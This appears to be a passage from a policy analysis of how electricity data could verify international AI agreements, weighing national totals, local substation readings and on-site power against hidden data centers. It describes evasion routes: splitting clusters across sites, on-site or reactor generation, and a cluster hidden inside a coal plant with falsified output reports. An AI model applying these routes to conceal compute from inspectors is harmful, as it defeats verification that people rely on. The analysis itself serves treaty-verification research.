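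Air conditioning makes demand vary with the weather. In October 2026 Chinese households used 6.4 per cent less electricity than a year earlier, mainly because unusual heat in eastern and central China the previous October did not return, according to 世界新聞網's *中國10月全社會用電量 同比增長1.6%* (2026). The fall was about 7.4 TWh, equal to a load of 10 GW running all month. A hidden 1 GW cluster that started up on 1 October would have used 0.7 TWh. Analysts can adjust for temperature, but the adjustment would have to be accurate to within a few per cent for them to see the cluster.

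The gap between electricity and GDP growth also closed in 2025, when both grew by 5.0 per cent, according to the regulator's electricity figure and the GDP figure in 国家统计局's *中华人民共和国2025年国民经济和社会发展统计公报* (2026). In the first ten months of 2026 electricity growth slowed to 3.7 per cent. Someone who treated any excess of electricity growth over GDP growth as hidden demand would have suspected an enormous project in the early 2020s and found no sign of it growing in 2025.

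### What proposed AI agreements ask of energy data

Researchers who design international agreements on AI have considered energy data mainly as a way to find undeclared data centers. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists energy monitoring among ten methods of checking compliance and classes it as a national technical means, a method that one country can use without the other's permission. A government could steal data from the rival's grid or measure activity on that grid with its own devices.

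Wasil and colleagues cite as a precedent economists' comparisons of China's energy use with its GDP growth. The precedent is weak for this purpose because those economists were looking for exaggerations of a percentage point or more in national growth, while a million chips would use about a twelfth of 1 per cent of China's electricity. The comparison can also give false alarms, as the 2020s show. Wasil and colleagues do recognise that coarse measurements may catch only large violations.

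They also suggest converting a site's electricity use into an amount of computing. Suppose inspectors know that a site uses 87.6 GWh a year and that each H100-equivalent draws 1 kW. The site could then be running 10,000 of them without a break. If its chips are newer and do twice as much work per watt, it has the computing capacity of 20,000. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* puts the improvement in performance per watt at about 1.6 times a year. At that rate, a project that needs 1 GW today could do the same work on about 240 MW in three years:

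1 GW ÷ 1.6³ = 0.24 GW

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would prohibit any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of AI computing. Its timetable assumes that one H100-equivalent performs 10¹⁵ of these a second, so 10,000 of them would reach the limit in 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours. At 10 MW, they would use:

10 MW × 27.8 hours = 278 MWh

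About 360 such runs would use 0.1 TWh, the smallest increment in China's published total. If the chips worked at half the assumed speed, each run would use twice as much electricity, which is still far too little to show up in that total. Electricity data can help find a building where someone could break the rule, but they can't show whether anyone has.

Scher and his co-authors rate power monitoring as very useful for international checks on clusters of 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents, and give it no rating for smaller ones. Their argument rests on individual sites rather than national totals. A site with hundreds of thousands of chips needs large transmission lines, which show up even in publicly available satellite images. Burying the lines would take a long time, and the digging would be visible to satellites. Inspectors could then visit every site that draws a lot of power, including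 aluminium smelters and desalination plants, to check that none had been turned into a data center. The draft treaty schedules these visits for the first ten days. Its drafters also expect governments to share electricity data more willingly than most other intelligence.

This argument works better for 100,000 chips than for 10,000. A load of 100 MW is large for an industrial site, but an ordinary factory or big hospital campus might draw 10 MW, and a power line to either would not look odd. Koopmanschap and Barten are more cautious. They rate power monitoring as effective at 100,000 H100-equivalents and partly effective at 10,000 if nobody is hiding the site. If someone is hiding it, their ratings drop to partly effective at 100,000 and ineffective at 10,000.

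Scher had also been more doubtful in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, which he wrote with Lisa Thiergart. They consider a state that trains one AI system across many sites. If it split 100,000 H100 chips evenly among twenty sites, each site would have 5,000 chips and draw only about 6 MW, as much as some 5,500 American homes. Scher and Thiergart think this is probably too little for power data to help. They argue that a government determined to break an agreement could afford a 30 per cent cost penalty for working across separate sites.

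They therefore recommend tracking chips rather than looking for data centers. Fewer than 20 factories make AI chips, so inspectors could follow new chips from the factory to their destination. An agreement would also regulate the chips themselves, and most data centers have few or none. The comparison between missing chips and errors in Chinese electricity data supports this advice. Its main weakness is that inspectors would still have to find the chips that governments and companies bought before tracking began.

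Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, do not use grid data at all. They propose six largely independent layers of checks:

- security features built into the chips
- devices that intercept data passing between chips
- sensors that measure physical signs such as power use
- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence work

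The power sensors would sit inside data centers that inspectors already know about. Inspectors would compare the measured power with what the declared computing work should need, and a large difference could reveal undeclared work. This is like an energy balance for a single building, which is much easier than a national one because the inspectors know what equipment is there. But it might require millions of sensors, one for each chip, unless inspectors accepted larger errors and fitted one to each rack. The sensors also wouldn't help find secret sites. To find those, Baker and colleagues rely mainly on people and on records of where chips have gone, with satellite images as a supplement.

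Their approach leaves out the grid, but five of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include some form of power monitoring. Power monitoring covers very different kinds of data, and a rival can get only some of them on its own.

| Energy data | Whose cooperation it needs | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Published national and provincial totals | None, as long as the government publishes them | Errors can be far larger than the project |
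| Satellite images of power lines and substations | None | They show capacity, and small sites need no unusual lines |
| Stolen grid data, or a rival's own sensors | None, but spies may be caught | Coverage is likely to be patchy |
| A utility's customer records | The utility, and in practice its government | They miss on-site generation and may contain false labels |
| Power meters inside data centers | The operator | They work only at sites inspectors know about |

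Koopmanschap and Barten say power monitoring requires the utility's cooperation, because they mean access to customer records. Wasil and his co-authors say a country can do it alone, because they mean espionage. Both classifications are reasonable. A treaty that gives inspectors customer records would let them look for individual steady loads of 10 MW. Without a treaty, an outsider who has no spies in the utility is left with the first two rows of the table.

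### What local and hourly data would change

AI clusters are easier to detect in electricity statistics for a smaller area. In Shanghai, a 1 GW cluster would use 4.2 per cent of the city's electricity, about 50 times its share of the national total. The city's electricity use grew by 5.3 per cent in 2025, or about 10.5 TWh. A 1 GW cluster running all year would have made up more than four-fifths of that increase, so city planners would have wanted to know what it was. A 100 MW cluster, at 0.4 per cent of the city's use, could still go unnoticed.

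A provincial balance also depends on electricity that crosses the province's boundary. Shanghai generated 109.1 TWh in 2025 and brought in almost all the rest of its supply, nearly 100 TWh, from elsewhere in China. A 1 per cent error in that second amount would be about 1 TWh, more than a 100 MW cluster uses in a year.

Peak demand is a poor measure for detecting a constant load. Shanghai had 54 hot days in 2025, and its summer peak rose by nearly 2 GW, or 4.6 per cent, to 42.16 GW. The winter peak rose by 3 GW as heating demand recovered. Either change could have masked a new 1 GW cluster. Demand in the early morning would be a better guide. The largest gap between the highest and lowest load was 17.15 GW. If it occurred on the day of the summer peak, the lowest load was about 25 GW, and the cluster would have made up 4 per cent of it. Analysts would have to compare many mild nights from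 before and after the cluster began drawing power.

Hourly figures for the whole country would help much less. China's national load reached a record 1,560 GW in August 2026, almost 50 GW above the previous year's peak, according to SMM's *Total Electricity Consumption in August Exceeds 1 Trillion kWh Again* (2026). A 1 GW cluster would be 0.06 per cent of the 2026 peak.

The most useful data come from the equipment that supplies a single neighbourhood or industrial estate. If a substation normally delivers 40 MW, a new 10 MW load raises its output by a quarter, while a 1 per cent metering error is only 0.4 MW. With these readings, a utility could find clusters far too small to appear in provincial figures. It would then need to check which customers had a good reason for the extra demand. Foreign analysts could do the same only if they were given the readings or stole them.

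On-site generation can defeat even this search. Koopmanschap and Barten consider it a fairly simple way to hide a load of any size, and note that policies encouraging data centers to supply their own power could make it look normal. Scher and Thiergart mention naval reactors as a possible source. The US Navy has at least 100, each able to supply from tens of megawatts to a few hundred. Scher and Thiergart think a state could secretly set up hundreds of megawatts for a project spread over several sites, though not easily.

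Wasil and his co-authors suggest that a data center could also evade monitoring if it were put inside a power station. Power lines, smoke and cooling towers would look normal there. A 4 GW coal-fired station that normally used 6 per cent of its output for its own equipment would appear to use 8.5 per cent if it ran at full power and also supplied a 100 MW cluster on the premises. The utility could notice this by comparing the station with others of the same design, provided the operator reported total output and deliveries to the grid honestly. If the operator left the cluster's share out of its reported output, own use would still appear to be 6 per cent. The clues would then be the extra coal, about 350,000 tonnes a year, and anything inspectors or informants saw inside the station.
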